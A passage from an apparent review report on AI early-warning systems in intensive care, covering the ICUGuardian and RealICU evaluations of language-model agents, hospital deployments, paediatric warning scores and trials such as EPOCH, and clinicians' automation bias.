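| GPT-5.5 alone | 54.1% | 483 | 19.4% | 193 | 85.0% | 799 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 62.3% | 3,253 | 12.0% | 350 | 79.1% | 2,159 |
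| LightGBM | 42.6% | 1,874 | – | – | – | – |
| Fixed rules | 49.2% | 1,285 | 84.6% | 6,710 | 71.8% | 2,707 |
| Fixed rules, repeats muted for 12 hours | – | – | 69.7% | 714 | 70.9% | 409 |

ICUGuardian predicted 48 of the 61 treatments, compared with 25 for Qwen3.5 alone, and sent less than a third as many alerts. Because there were only 61 treatments, ICUGuardian's true sensitivity could be from about 69% to 88%.

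ICUGuardian gave fewer alerts mostly because it repeated them less. With repeated alerts about the same treatment grouped together, ICUGuardian gave 214 separate warnings, Qwen3.5 alone gave 248 and LightGBM gave 276. ICUGuardian's warnings were also right more often, with 22% matching a treatment, compared with 10% for Qwen3.5 alone and 9% for LightGBM. LightGBM had no muting in this test, so its 1,874 alerts overstate how noisy it would have to be in a hospital.

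The fixed rules could also have been stronger. For single measurements, they checked only the latest value each hour, so they missed a low reading if a normal one followed before the check. A bedside monitor checks continuously and would catch nearly all the low saturations. For organ dysfunction, the rules with muting found about as many events as ICUGuardian, and the small difference could be due to chance, but ICUGuardian needed fewer than half as many alerts.

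### What memory and the repeat rule contributed

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time and repeated the test on the 50 MIMIC-IV stays to find out which parts mattered. The last column shows the total number of alerts for all three kinds of event.

| Version | Treatments anticipated | Organ dysfunction found | Single measurements found | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ICUGuardian | 84.0% | 71.4% | 94.8% | 499 |
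| Instructions instead of the fixed rule | 72.0% | 48.0% | 91.4% | 622 |
| No running record | 52.0% | 23.4% | 51.7% | 542 |
| No plan | 36.0% | 27.4% | 41.4% | 588 |
| Qwen3.5 alone | 40.0% | 13.1% | 84.5% | 1,209 |

The running record made the biggest difference for organ dysfunction. To check whether a patient's SOFA score has risen by two points, a doctor has to calculate six organ scores and compare them with earlier values. On its own, Qwen3.5 had a SOFA calculator but could skip using it or fail to save the result, whereas updating these values is a compulsory step in ICUGuardian.

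The fixed rule made the most difference to alerts about single measurements. When the researchers replaced it with written instructions to avoid repeats, those alerts rose from 76 to 237 and the agent found slightly fewer events. The agent also detected less organ dysfunction, which is surprising because the rule can only block alerts. An LLM told not to repeat itself probably also withholds some new warnings. With the rule in place, it can propose alerts freely because the software filters them.

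The version without a plan also lacked the list of deterioration criteria, so some of its drop in performance may be due to the missing list rather than the missing plan. The results for treatments are based on only 25 events in these stays, so each event accounts for four percentage points. The overall pattern held when GPT-5.5 replaced Qwen3.5 inside ICUGuardian, which suggests that the design helps more than one model.

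### False alerts, missed treatments and workload

Of the 271 alerts about treatments, 195 (72%) concerned a treatment that had no eligible event during the patient's stay. In 128 of these cases, the patient never received the treatment during the stay. The other 67 appear to concern treatments that the patient received but the test excluded, for example because staff had planned them.

Of the 128 alerts, 83 had some basis because the patient had a relevant abnormality at the time, such as low blood pressure before a warning about drugs to raise it. Staff may have solved the problem with fluids or decided that the patient could tolerate it. A doctor might have found some of these alerts useful, but following all of them would have meant starting many treatments that the patients' own teams considered unnecessary.

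ICUGuardian missed 13 of the 61 treatments. In seven of these cases, it had recorded the abnormality but classed the patient as not yet meeting the criteria. For example, it identified one patient's clotting disorder but found no record of active bleeding, so it didn't warn that the patient might need plasma. Clinicians often record bleeding in clinical notes, which the agent couldn't read. The repeat rule caused one of the 13 misses.

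There were 505 alerts about treatments and single measurements in 317.5 patient-days, equivalent to about 32 a day in a 20-bed unit. Including alerts about organ dysfunction would roughly double that. The 50 MIMIC-IV stays produced 499 alerts of all three kinds. If those stays were of average length, a 20-bed unit would get about 63 alerts a day, or one every 23 minutes. A nurse with two patients would see about three in a 12-hour shift, but a doctor covering the whole unit overnight would see about 30. Some would arrive in pairs, because the same fall in blood pressure can produce both a measurement alert and a treatment alert.

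These alerts would add to the bedside alarms, which ICUGuardian doesn't replace. Qwen3.5 alone would have produced far more alerts, about 129 a day for treatments and single measurements.

An ordinary unit would probably get fewer alerts, because Yang and colleagues chose stays with events. They aimed for six events per stay, while the median was four among the MIMIC-IV stays they could choose from. But the PPV would probably be lower too, and they warn against using their figures to estimate PPV in routine care.

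### How doctors rated the alerts and answers

Three ICU physicians judged the timing of 46 alerts. For each alert, they saw the patient's record at the time of the alert and when staff started the treatment, without being told which was which. They rated how appropriate a warning would have been at each point, from 1 to 5. The alerts came a median of 4.8 hours before treatment, and 83% of the ratings for alert times were 3 or higher, which meant acceptable.

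This result overstates the agent's everyday performance because of how the researchers selected the alerts. They started from treatments that patients had received and picked one ICUGuardian alert for each. If no alert matched, they took the nearest one for the same treatment. The doctors therefore rated none of the 128 alerts about treatments that the patient didn't receive, which are the ones most likely to be wrong.

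The main result of the review was also inconclusive. The doctors rated alert times 3.70 on average and actual treatment times 3.49, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −0.10 to 0.51). Ratings fell to 2.73 for the five alerts that came more than 12 hours before treatment. The doctors saw the two moments in chronological order, and 44 of the 46 alerts came first, so they could have guessed which moment was the software's alert.

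Staff can also ask ICUGuardian questions, such as why it sent an alert. Yang and colleagues prepared 1,020 questions and had another LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, mark the answers. They asked each system only about events it had detected, so ICUGuardian answered 732 questions. It made a serious error in 7.4% of its answers, most often by inventing a fact or suggesting a diagnosis that the data didn't support. On the 512 questions that both systems answered, the rate was 7.0% for ICUGuardian and 19.7% for Qwen3.5 alone. A unit that asked ICUGuardian 40 questions a day would get about three answers with a serious error.

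The three physicians then asked 207 questions of their own. They considered 93.7% of ICUGuardian's answers usable and raised a safety concern about 2.4%, compared with 8.2% for Qwen3.5 alone. Their strictness varied widely, with one physician rating 19% of the answers good enough to use directly and another 79%.

### What a replay can't show

In a replay, the agent can't affect the patient. Suppose ICUGuardian warns at 2 pm that a patient may soon need drugs to raise blood pressure, and staff start them at 6 pm. This counts as a success in the replay, but it doesn't show whether treatment at 2 pm would have helped. In a live unit, a doctor might respond to the alert by giving fluids and prevent the need for the drugs, and the same scoring method would count that useful alert as false.

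The warnings may also have come earlier in the replay than they would at the bedside. In two of the three databases, which supplied 75 of the 100 stays, the replay made blood results available as soon as staff took the sample. The laboratory would have needed time to analyse it, so the agent had some results before any doctor could have. This early access helped all the methods, not just the agent.

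The researchers also replayed only the last 72 hours of the 64 stays, out of 100, that were longer than that. The end of a stay isn't typical, since most patients are about to leave the unit and others are about to die. A live system has to work from admission, when it has much less history to draw on.

A replay also cannot measure alarm fatigue, because nobody receives the alerts. Yang and colleagues propose larger studies covering whole stays, followed by supervised tests in working ICUs. A hospital could first run the agent in silent mode, which would reveal delayed results and missing records before staff received any alerts.

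### RealICU: judging advice with hindsight

The treatment test for ICUGuardian assumes that the treating doctors were right. If they didn't start a treatment, a warning about it counts as false, even if they should have. In *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether an LLM's advice is correct rather than whether it matches what staff did.

Five senior ICU physicians reviewed 94 stays from MIMIC-IV using the full record, including what happened later. At least two of them labelled each of 930 half-hour periods. They recorded whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating, which acute problems needed attention, which actions would probably help within the next hour, and which actions would be dangerous. The LLMs had to judge each period using only data from up to that point.

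The physicians also rated 2,196 actions that staff had taken. They considered 72% best practice, 22% acceptable and 5% potentially harmful. One in ten of the half-hour periods included at least one potentially harmful action. A model that imitated staff perfectly would repeat those mistakes, although its actions would be acceptable or better about 95% of the time.

RealICU still partly measures how well an LLM imitates staff. Its recommended actions are the staff actions that the physicians approved, plus any they thought staff had missed. In one period, the recommended actions were to give the patient water and record the patient's weight, because those were the actions in the record. An LLM that suggested something equally sensible would have got no credit unless a physician had also thought of it.

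Shen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-235B in four set-ups. In the first three, the model received the whole record so far, only the current half-hour, or five earlier periods that software had selected as relevant. In the fourth, it worked inside ICU-Evo, the researchers' own agent, which keeps recent data, trends, a list of critical events, summaries of the stay and hypotheses about the patient. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, which could list up to five problems and five actions each time.

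| What GPT-5.4 received | Patient's status correct | Acute problems found | Recommended actions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record so far | 29.4% | 34.8% | 30.0% |
| Current half-hour only | 23.3% | 29.3% | 28.1% |
| Selected earlier periods | 28.8% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| ICU-Evo's memory | 31.2% | 57.0% | 53.4% |

The LLM did barely better with the whole record than with only the last half-hour of it, apparently because it couldn't pick out what mattered from days of measurements. An organised memory helped much more. This agrees with the ICUGuardian results, although the questions differed between the two tests.

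Every set-up did poorly at classifying the patient's status. The best, Gemini with ICU-Evo, was right 45.9% of the time. Because 63% of the periods were stable, a program that always answered "stable" would have been right more often than any of the LLMs, but it would never identify a deteriorating patient. It would score about 0.26 on macro-F1, a measure that gives the three categories equal weight (1 is perfect), compared with 0.37 for Gemini with ICU-Evo.

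Gemini scored far higher, 0.99 on a similar measure, when it could see the whole stay, including what happened later. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models have enough medical knowledge but struggle to combine evidence as it arrives. That may be partly true, but some of the gap is unavoidable, because nobody can know at noon what a blood test will show at 6 pm. The researchers didn't test doctors under the same restriction, so the study can't show how much better a good clinician would have done.

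### How often the advice was harmful

*RealICU* reports that up to 47.3% of an agent's recommendations were potentially harmful. That 47.3%, for GPT-5.4 with ICU-Evo, contradicts the paper's own breakdown by disease, in which the same system's rate ranges from 10% to 18% in the five largest groups. Those groups include about 82% of the patients, so the remaining patients would need an impossible rate of almost 200% for the overall rate to reach 47.3%.

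The paper also describes 394 harmful recommendations by this system, which would be about 8% of the total if it made five recommendations in each of the 930 periods. The 47.3% may instead be close to the share of periods with at least one harmful recommendation, since 394 is 42% of 930. Gemini's overall rate of 30.0% is likewise inconsistent with its rates in the five groups, which range from 9% to 12%.

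A rate of around 10% would still be serious, because an agent that made five recommendations every half-hour would give a dangerous one about once an hour. But the lower figures weaken the researchers' argument that an agent that suggests more of the right actions must also suggest more harmful ones. In the GPT-5.4 breakdown, ICU-Evo gave more harmful advice than the set-up with selected earlier periods in three disease groups and less in two.

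In one of the paper's examples of such advice, a 55-year-old woman with a severe brain haemorrhage had repeated rises in the pressure inside her skull. ICU-Evo had stored the hypothesis that she would need aggressive treatment with concentrated salt solution or similar drugs, which draw water out of the brain. It recommended them again on day eight. By then her sodium had reached 155, well above normal, and the physicians had marked further routine doses as dangerous. The agent's summary of current trends was empty for that half-hour, so it did not include her high sodium.

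Another example suggests that the scoring can go wrong. A patient with a heart defect normally had an oxygen saturation between 85% and 93%. The physicians warned against raising it above 95% and advised giving oxygen only if it fell below 85% or the patient had symptoms. ICU-Evo recommended a target of 88% to 92% and advised against giving too much oxygen. This differs slightly from the physicians' advice, but the target is below their 95% limit. The software that compares the wording of recommendations and warnings still counted it as harmful.

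Memory can also preserve an early mistake, since a hypothesis formed on the first day can keep influencing the advice after new results have contradicted it. When the researchers removed the stored hypotheses from ICU-Evo, the share of recommended actions that Qwen3-235B found rose from 35.7% to 42.0%. ICUGuardian should reduce this risk by separating data from alerts, but an LLM writes its summaries and assessments too. Yang and colleagues cite RealICU but didn't test ICUGuardian on it.

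Shen and colleagues also built a much larger test of 11,862 periods, with Gemini providing the hindsight labels. Gemini's labels agreed closely with the physicians' on the smaller set. On the larger set, GPT-5.4 with ICU-Evo gave harmful advice 9% of the time and Qwen3-235B 29%. Gemini was also one of the models tested, and its results on the larger set may look better than they should because they were scored against its own labels.

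### Language models in working hospitals

Several hospitals in China have announced LLMs for intensive care, mostly in promotional reports. 第一现场's *重症救治迎来“AI队友”，AI黑科技把ICU诊疗效率拉高至少30倍* (2026) describes Qiyuan, a model in use in Guangdong province, as the first intensive care LLM in the world to reach clinical practice. According to the report, Qiyuan monitors vital signs in real time, summarises a patient's history within five seconds, answers questions about intensive care with 95% accuracy and writes records 30 times faster than before. The report gives no figures for alerts, missed patients or deaths.

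Haihe Hospital in Tianjin launched an intensive care LLM and related software in August 2026 with the company Winning Health and the city's national supercomputing centre. The announcement, *天津市海河医院、卫宁健康与国家超算天津中心联合发布重症大模型及AI原生应用* (第一财经, 2026), came from Winning Health and contains no results.

吴, 薛 and 吴 (2026), in *智慧重症+老年AI 守护88岁败血症老人*, report that the warning system at Zhejiang Hospital in Hangzhou has run for six years and collected data on more than 4,000 ICU patients. It tracks measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and urine output. The hospital claims that the system predicts sepsis with 89% accuracy and up to eight hours' warning. The article describes an 88-year-old man with sepsis whose predicted risk kept rising. Doctors changed his antibiotics and supported his circulation early, and he left the ICU a week later.

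One recovery isn't enough evidence that the warning made the difference. Accuracy is also a poor measure of a warning system, because if 10% of patients develop sepsis, a system that never warned anyone would be 90% accurate. The article doesn't describe the working system as an LLM, and the system began operating before hospitals had access to models like ChatGPT. The hospital's intensive care LLM, Maicim, is a separate project, and its developers are still working on enabling it to assess the risk of failure in several organs.

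Hospitals have more experience with LLMs that answer when a clinician asks than with agents that review patients every hour. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) describes Med-Go, which doctors at East Hospital in Shanghai developed to retrieve patients' histories and suggest ideas in complicated cases. More than 30 other major hospitals now use it, according to the hospital team and local government. Some doctors were reluctant to use it at first because an answer could take 20 to 40 seconds, a delay that would hardly matter in an hourly review. When Med-Go and a doctor disagree, the doctor decides.

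*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built into Epic's record system at a European university hospital. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information, summarise records or draft notes. They gave less feedback than the 28 doctors in the pilot had, and Yuksel recommends automated monitoring to compensate. An ICU with an hourly agent would face the same problem. It would also have to check the patients the agent never flagged, since no alert would prompt staff to report a missed case.

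## Early warning for critically ill children

Researchers tested ICUGuardian and the other hourly agents on adult records. A hospital couldn't use these systems unchanged in a paediatric ICU, because a measurement that signals danger in an adult may be normal in a baby. Children also die in hospital far less often than adults, so developers have few deaths to train a model on, and researchers struggle to show in trials that a warning saves lives.

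### One heart rate at five ages

The Bedside Paediatric Early Warning System (BedsidePEWS) is a score for children on ordinary wards. Nurses give points for heart rate, systolic blood pressure, breathing rate, effort of breathing, oxygen saturation, oxygen treatment and how quickly colour returns to the skin after they press it. The total ranges from 0 to 26. *Development and initial validation of the Bedside Paediatric Early Warning System score* (Parshuram, Hutchison and Middaugh, 2009) sets separate limits for five age groups. The table applies them to a heart rate of 145.

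| Age | Heart rates that score 0 | Points for a rate of 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 111–149 | 0 |
| 3–12 months | 101–149 | 0 |
| 1–4 years | 91–119 | 1 |
| 4–12 years | 71–109 | 2 |
| Over 12 years | 61–99 | 4 |

Adult scores are badly wrong for babies. A two-month-old with a heart rate of 145, a breathing rate of 40 and a systolic pressure of 75 would get no points for these signs on BedsidePEWS, but 3 points for each on the adult NEWS chart. The NEWS total of 9 would trigger an emergency assessment.

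Limits based on healthy children don't suit intensive care either. In *Heart Rate and Blood Pressure Centile Curves and Distributions by Age*, Eytan, Goodwin and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.1 billion readings from 3,677 patients in two ICUs at a Toronto children's hospital. A large share of patients aged two or older had heart rates above the limits in widely used resuscitation guidelines. This may help explain why most heart rate alarms in the Philadelphia video study were accurate but needed no action.

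A unit that based its alarm limits on the Toronto figures would probably get fewer alarms. But the figures come from very sick children, many of them on drugs that affect the heart, so a value that is common among them isn't necessarily safe.

Congenital heart disease adds another difficulty, because some children with it always have low oxygen levels. BedsidePEWS gives 2 points for a saturation of 90% or lower, so a child whose normal saturation is 85% starts with 2 points. *Early Changes in Near-Infrared Spectroscopy Are Associated With Cardiac Arrest in Children* notes that no severity score had been validated for children with congenital heart disease. Its researchers found 160 first cardiac arrests in a 26-bed cardiac ICU in Dallas over about eight years. That is about 20 a year, which is little data for training a model.

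Public databases are also smaller for children. In *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings*, Devadiga, Singh and colleagues introduced one from an eight-bed paediatric ICU in Delhi. After ten years of admissions, 621 children had monitor recordings complete enough for the researchers' main model.

### The EPOCH trial

In its first test, BedsidePEWS had an AUROC of 0.91. Parshuram and colleagues compared 60 children who needed urgent ICU admission with 120 ward patients who didn't. At a score of 8 or more, sensitivity was 82% and specificity 93%. But a third of the children in the study needed urgent admission. If only 1% of the children on a ward did, the positive predictive value would be about 11%.

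The EPOCH trial tested whether using BedsidePEWS helped children. It randomly assigned 21 hospitals in seven countries either to introduce the score (10 hospitals) or to continue without a severity score (11). All had a paediatric ICU and doctors on site at all hours. The trial counted deaths among children who had spent at least part of their stay on a ward, wherever in the hospital they died.

Along with the score, the hospitals introduced a new vital-signs chart, staff training, and recommendations for each level of the score, as Parshuram, Dryden-Palmer and colleagues (2015) describe in *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*. The recommendations covered how often to take measurements, who should review the child and when to consult the ICU. Researchers collected data for 26 weeks beforehand, allowed five weeks for the change, and then followed outcomes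 for a year.

| Outcome | BedsidePEWS | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 discharges | 1.93 | 1.56 | 1.01 (0.61–1.69) |
| Late ICU admissions and related events per 1,000 patient-days | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.77 (0.61–0.97) |

The trial covered 144,539 discharges and found no effect of BedsidePEWS on deaths. The higher death rate in the BedsidePEWS hospitals disappeared once the researchers adjusted for pre-trial differences.

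The second row covers children who deteriorated badly before they reached the ICU. These include, for example, children who needed a breathing tube before the transfer or within an hour of arrival, or who needed chest compressions. They also include children who died on the ward, unless they had an order not to resuscitate. These events were 23% less common with BedsidePEWS after adjustment. In a hospital with 100 occupied children's beds, that would mean about 24 a year instead of 31.

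### Better care without a measurable fall in deaths

Late admissions can fall without a visible effect on mortality because most of these children survive anyway. With usual care, there were about 3.3 late admissions per 1,000 discharges, so a 23% reduction would prevent about 0.75. If one in ten of those would have led to a death, BedsidePEWS would save 0.075 lives per 1,000 discharges. That is about 5% of all deaths, far too few for EPOCH to detect.

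The researchers designed the trial to detect an 18% reduction from an expected 5.1 deaths per 1,000 admissions. At the actual rate of 1.56, detecting the same percentage reduction would require more than half a million children, even if researchers could randomise them individually.

They had also agreed that preventing fewer than one death per 1,000 admissions wouldn't be a compelling reason to change practice. The 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 0.80 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 0.81 more, which rules out a benefit of one per 1,000. But so few children died that preventing one death per 1,000 would have meant saving nearly two-thirds of them. EPOCH doesn't rule out a one-in-five reduction in deaths, which would have been well worth having.

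Early warning also cannot prevent every death. EPOCH counted deaths that doctors expected, including those of children with do-not-resuscitate orders. Parshuram and colleagues acknowledged beforehand that mortality might be too coarse a measure, and deaths too rare, to show a worthwhile difference. An editorialist also thought the trial might have had too few deaths and suggested combining mortality with other outcomes, according to HCPLive's *Bedside Pediatric Early Warning System Does Not Reduce All-Cause Mortality*.

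There is still reason to doubt how much care improved. Patient Safety Solutions' *Pediatric Early Warning System Fails* (2018) lists the outcomes that didn't differ significantly, including cardiac arrests, urgent calls to doctors and how ill children were when they reached the ICU. If staff had been transferring children much earlier, the children should have been less ill on arrival. The count of late admissions also depends on when staff choose to treat. If they move a child two hours before inserting a breathing tube, instead of 30 minutes before, the admission no longer counts as late, even if the child does no better.

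Christopher Parshuram, who led the trial, is a named inventor of BedsidePEWS and held shares in the company that sells it. The researchers kept him away from the randomisation and the analysis.

### One model for the whole hospital

Newer models replace fixed points with weights learned from children's records. Strutz, Liang and colleagues built one, pCREST, for emergency departments, wards and ICUs (*Machine Learning for Predicting Critical Events Among Hospitalized Children*, 2025). Its inputs include age, location, vital signs, blood results and long-term illnesses. It estimates the chance that, within 12 hours, a child will die or need a ventilator or drugs to support the circulation.

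The researchers trained pCREST, a decision-tree model, at two US hospitals and tested it on 41,649 admissions at a third, where 6.1% of patients had such an event. They compared it with their earlier ward model, pCART, and with a version of BedsidePEWS that used only vital signs. The last column shows the estimated share of all admissions each tool would flag, calculated from the rounded figures in the column before it.

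| Tool | AUROC | Children flagged per true case, at 80% sensitivity | Share of admissions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| pCREST | 0.86 | 6 | about 29% |
| pCART | 0.82 | 9 | about 44% |
| Modified BedsidePEWS | 0.70 | 11 | about 54% |

pCREST would clearly reduce false alerts, but staff would still have to assess nearly three in ten children at some point. The comparison was also hard on BedsidePEWS, which lost items such as effort of breathing and had to work in units it wasn't designed for.

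Only 41 of the children in the test hospital died, so pCREST mostly predicts treatment. Its most important inputs were how much oxygen the child was receiving and which unit the child was in, both of which partly reflect decisions staff have already made. In the ICU, pCREST did about as well as a model trained only on ICU data. Staff could therefore use the same model as a child moves from the emergency department to the ICU, but so far the evidence comes only from past records.

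### A new definition of sepsis for children

The Sepsis-3 definition, which most of the adult models use, excluded children. Paediatric researchers relied on criteria from 2005 that also included many mild infections. *International Consensus Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Schlapbach, Watson and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 2005 criteria with the Phoenix criteria, developed from more than three million hospital encounters in five countries.

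A child with a suspected infection has sepsis if the Phoenix Sepsis Score is at least 2. The score gives up to 3 points for problems with the lungs, 6 for the circulation, 2 for clotting and 2 for the brain. Blood pressure limits depend on age, so a mean pressure of 35 mmHg scores 0 in a newborn, 1 at six months and 2 at 14 years. Among children who met the criteria within 24 hours, 7.1% died in the US hospitals studied, compared with 28.5% in the hospitals with fewer resources.

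The Phoenix sepsis criteria classify children who already have organ failure, and they aren't meant for screening. Long, Borland and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score in Children*, applied them to 6,232 children admitted through emergency departments in Australia and New Zealand with suspected sepsis. Only 4.9% met the criteria, and 27 of the 60 children who died did not meet them. Some of those 27 may have died of something else or deteriorated after the first day. The score also treats missing tests as normal, and more than 85% of the children lacked some of the clotting results.

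The criteria are met far more often in intensive care. In a Saudi paediatric ICU, 281 of 431 children with suspected sepsis (65%) met them, according to *External validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score*. A sepsis model's positive predictive value will therefore differ greatly between the two settings.

### Predicting who will meet the criteria

The Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) describes models that predict which children in emergency departments will meet the Phoenix sepsis criteria within 48 hours. Researchers used data from 1.6 million visits by children who didn't meet the criteria in their first four hours. The AUROC was above 0.92, but sepsis was so rare that, at high sensitivity, staff would have to evaluate 45 to 68 flagged children to find one case, a PPV of about 2%. Elizabeth Alpern, one of the researchers, suggests using a flag as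 a reason to reconsider sending a child home, not to start full sepsis treatment.

In *Machine learning model for daily prediction of pediatric sepsis using Phoenix criteria*, Chanci, Grunwell and colleagues (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.98 and an average PPV of 0.83. They used 63,875 stays in two paediatric ICUs in the same health system, training the model in one unit and testing it in the other. The AUROC is strikingly high compared with the 0.76 reported for the second version of Epic's sepsis model in adult ICUs.

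Part of the explanation may be that the model's strongest input overlapped with the outcome it was predicting. That input was a children's version of SOFA, which measures failure in the four organ systems used by Phoenix and in others. A child with a high SOFA score may be one abnormal result, or one suspected infection, away from meeting the Phoenix definition. Comparing children who start with the same SOFA score would show how much the model adds to that score.

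Joseph and Kaplan (2025), in *Predicting pediatric sepsis*, are more optimistic. They point out that the model gave about 19 hours' warning. They add that children with false alerts were three times as likely to die in hospital as the average patient, so staff might have had good reason to watch them closely. They also note that no known treatment stops an infection from turning into sepsis, which limits what staff can do with the extra hours. The test unit may have had few transplant and cancer patients, who are among those most at risk.

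Devadiga and colleagues used a model to predict shock up to eight hours ahead in the Delhi ICU, with an AUROC of 0.87. They defined shock as a ratio of heart rate to systolic pressure above an age-based limit, which ranged from 2.3 for the youngest babies to 0.77 for children over 12. The model's inputs included heart rate and blood pressure, so it was partly predicting the future values of its own inputs. More usefully, it still worked when the researchers reduced the readings to one an hour, as in hospitals where nurses record vital signs by hand.

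### A continuous index for cardiac units

After heart surgery, a child's organs can run short of oxygen before blood pressure falls. Tissues then take more oxygen from each litre of blood, so the blood returning to the heart contains less. Staff can measure the oxygen saturation of this venous blood only by taking a sample. Etiometry's IDO2 index uses bedside monitor data and other measurements to estimate the risk that the saturation is too low, and updates every five seconds.

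*Validation of the inadequate delivery of oxygen index* summarises earlier studies in children. In newborns who had undergone heart surgery, a high index predicted cardiac arrest two hours ahead. In children whom doctors already considered at high risk, a low index might help rule out an arrest. The paper's own patients were adults, and its data supported the company's application for FDA approval, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

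Abbas, Hussain and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Risk Analytic Tool (Index of Tissue Oxygen Delivery “IDO2”)*, studied 69 admissions to a cardiac ICU in Karachi, Pakistan. They compared the IDO2 index's average over 30 minutes with the blood sample that followed. This tests the estimate against a real measurement, but only in children from whom staff chose to take a sample. The study can't show whether displaying the index prevents cardiac arrests.

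### Few language model studies, and none of early warning

The largest LLM study of paediatric ICU records in this report concerned diagnosis. In *Fast, Accurate Assignment of Clinical Diagnoses From Patient Notes*, Martin, Payan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 10,081 notes from 3,317 admissions to a 48-bed unit in Colorado. They used it to classify whether each child had bacterial pneumonia, based on the first two days' notes. Compared with a registry compiled by trained reviewers, it had a sensitivity of 84.4% and a positive predictive value of 80.4%. Its accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 85.5% for answering "no" every time.

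A senior doctor then reviewed the 174 disagreements without knowing which answers came from GPT-4o, and sided with the model in 125. The model's most common mistake was accepting a diagnosis that doctors later withdrew, which would also be a problem in an early warning system. Its error rate was higher for Hispanic children (6.5%) than for others (4.5%), but the difference could be due to chance because the researchers tested many factors.

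*Assessing the capability of large language models* (Chanci, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested open-source models on examination-style questions in paediatric intensive care. An earlier version of the study found them weak at calculations, a serious fault because children's drug doses depend on weight. In another unit, 14 parents tried a GPT-4o chatbot that could use their child's record. None of these studies tested whether an LLM could predict a child's deterioration.

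Before trying an LLM for this purpose, a hospital could change only the age in a child's record and check whether the model's estimate changes as it should. A model that scored a heart rate of 145 the same at two months and at 14 years would be unsafe in a paediatric ICU, however well it did in adults.

Syfrah (2026) lists a trial of a multimodal LLM for children on ventilators in a paediatric ICU. The trial's main outcome is the number of days alive and off a ventilator in the first 28, which should be easier to influence than deaths. The listing gives an enrolment period of five years.

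## Why staff follow or reject an AI alert

The warning systems described so far, for adults and children, leave the final decision to a doctor or nurse. This protects patients only if staff can tell a wrong alert from a correct one and act on the difference. Automation bias means following a machine's output despite evidence that should have led to a different decision. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct alert.

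### A sepsis alert for a dialysis patient

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American about a disputed alert a few years ago in the emergency department, rather than intensive care. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While Hart was listening to the crew's report, the hospital's computer system flagged the woman for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required.

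When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys couldn't remove extra fluid, and he warned that a large volume could end up in her lungs. By his account, the charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding much fluid. A hospital spokesperson couldn't comment on a specific case but said the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

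In an earlier version of the story, Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the doctor ordered a slow infusion of fluids instead. Both versions rely on Hart's account. The alert, the protocol, his objection and the doctor's intervention are the same in both, but the treatment differs. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6873* (2026) reprints the Scientific American article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

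The alert may have been correct. Low blood pressure can be a sign of sepsis, and dialysis patients get infections too. In Hart's account, the danger arose when a warning of possible sepsis turned into an order for a standard treatment. Even Medicare's SEP-1 measure allows doctors to give less fluid if they record a good reason.

Neither article names the alert software or describes it as an LLM. An LLM that read the patient's notes might have found that the patient was on dialysis, but only if someone had already written it down, and the patient had just arrived.

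### Complaints from two California hospitals

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, estimates that about half of the alerts from the hospital's centralised monitoring team are false. He says hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that its tools support clinicians, who make the decisions, and that it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

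The figure is Mitchell's impression rather than a count. If it is right, the alerts have a PPV of about 50%. Epic's sepsis model didn't exceed that at any threshold in the Boston study. So even alerts that are fairly accurate by the standards of this field can be a burden if staff have to respond to each one in full.

At UC Davis Health, nurses objected to a chest sensor called the BioButton, which continuously measured heart rate, temperature and breathing. The hospital introduced it in 2023 on a bone marrow transplant unit for cancer patients. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, says the alerts reported changes in vital signs without giving specifics and often led nowhere. She also says managers had few clear answers when nurses asked how quickly they had to respond and how well the device worked on different body types.

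Managers also told the nurses that the sensor could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe argued that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke. Earlier signs include slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient, none of which the sensor measured.

The hospital stopped using the device after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed trouble in the sickest patients much sooner than the sensor did. UC Davis Health said it had tried the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and decided against it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. These explanations are compatible, but neither side gave figures.

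### Biased advice about breathing failure

Experiments can measure automation bias more reliably than nurses' accounts can, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read case descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a common reason for intensive care, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

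Participants saw two cases without help, then six with predictions from AI models that read chest X-rays. Three of these predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

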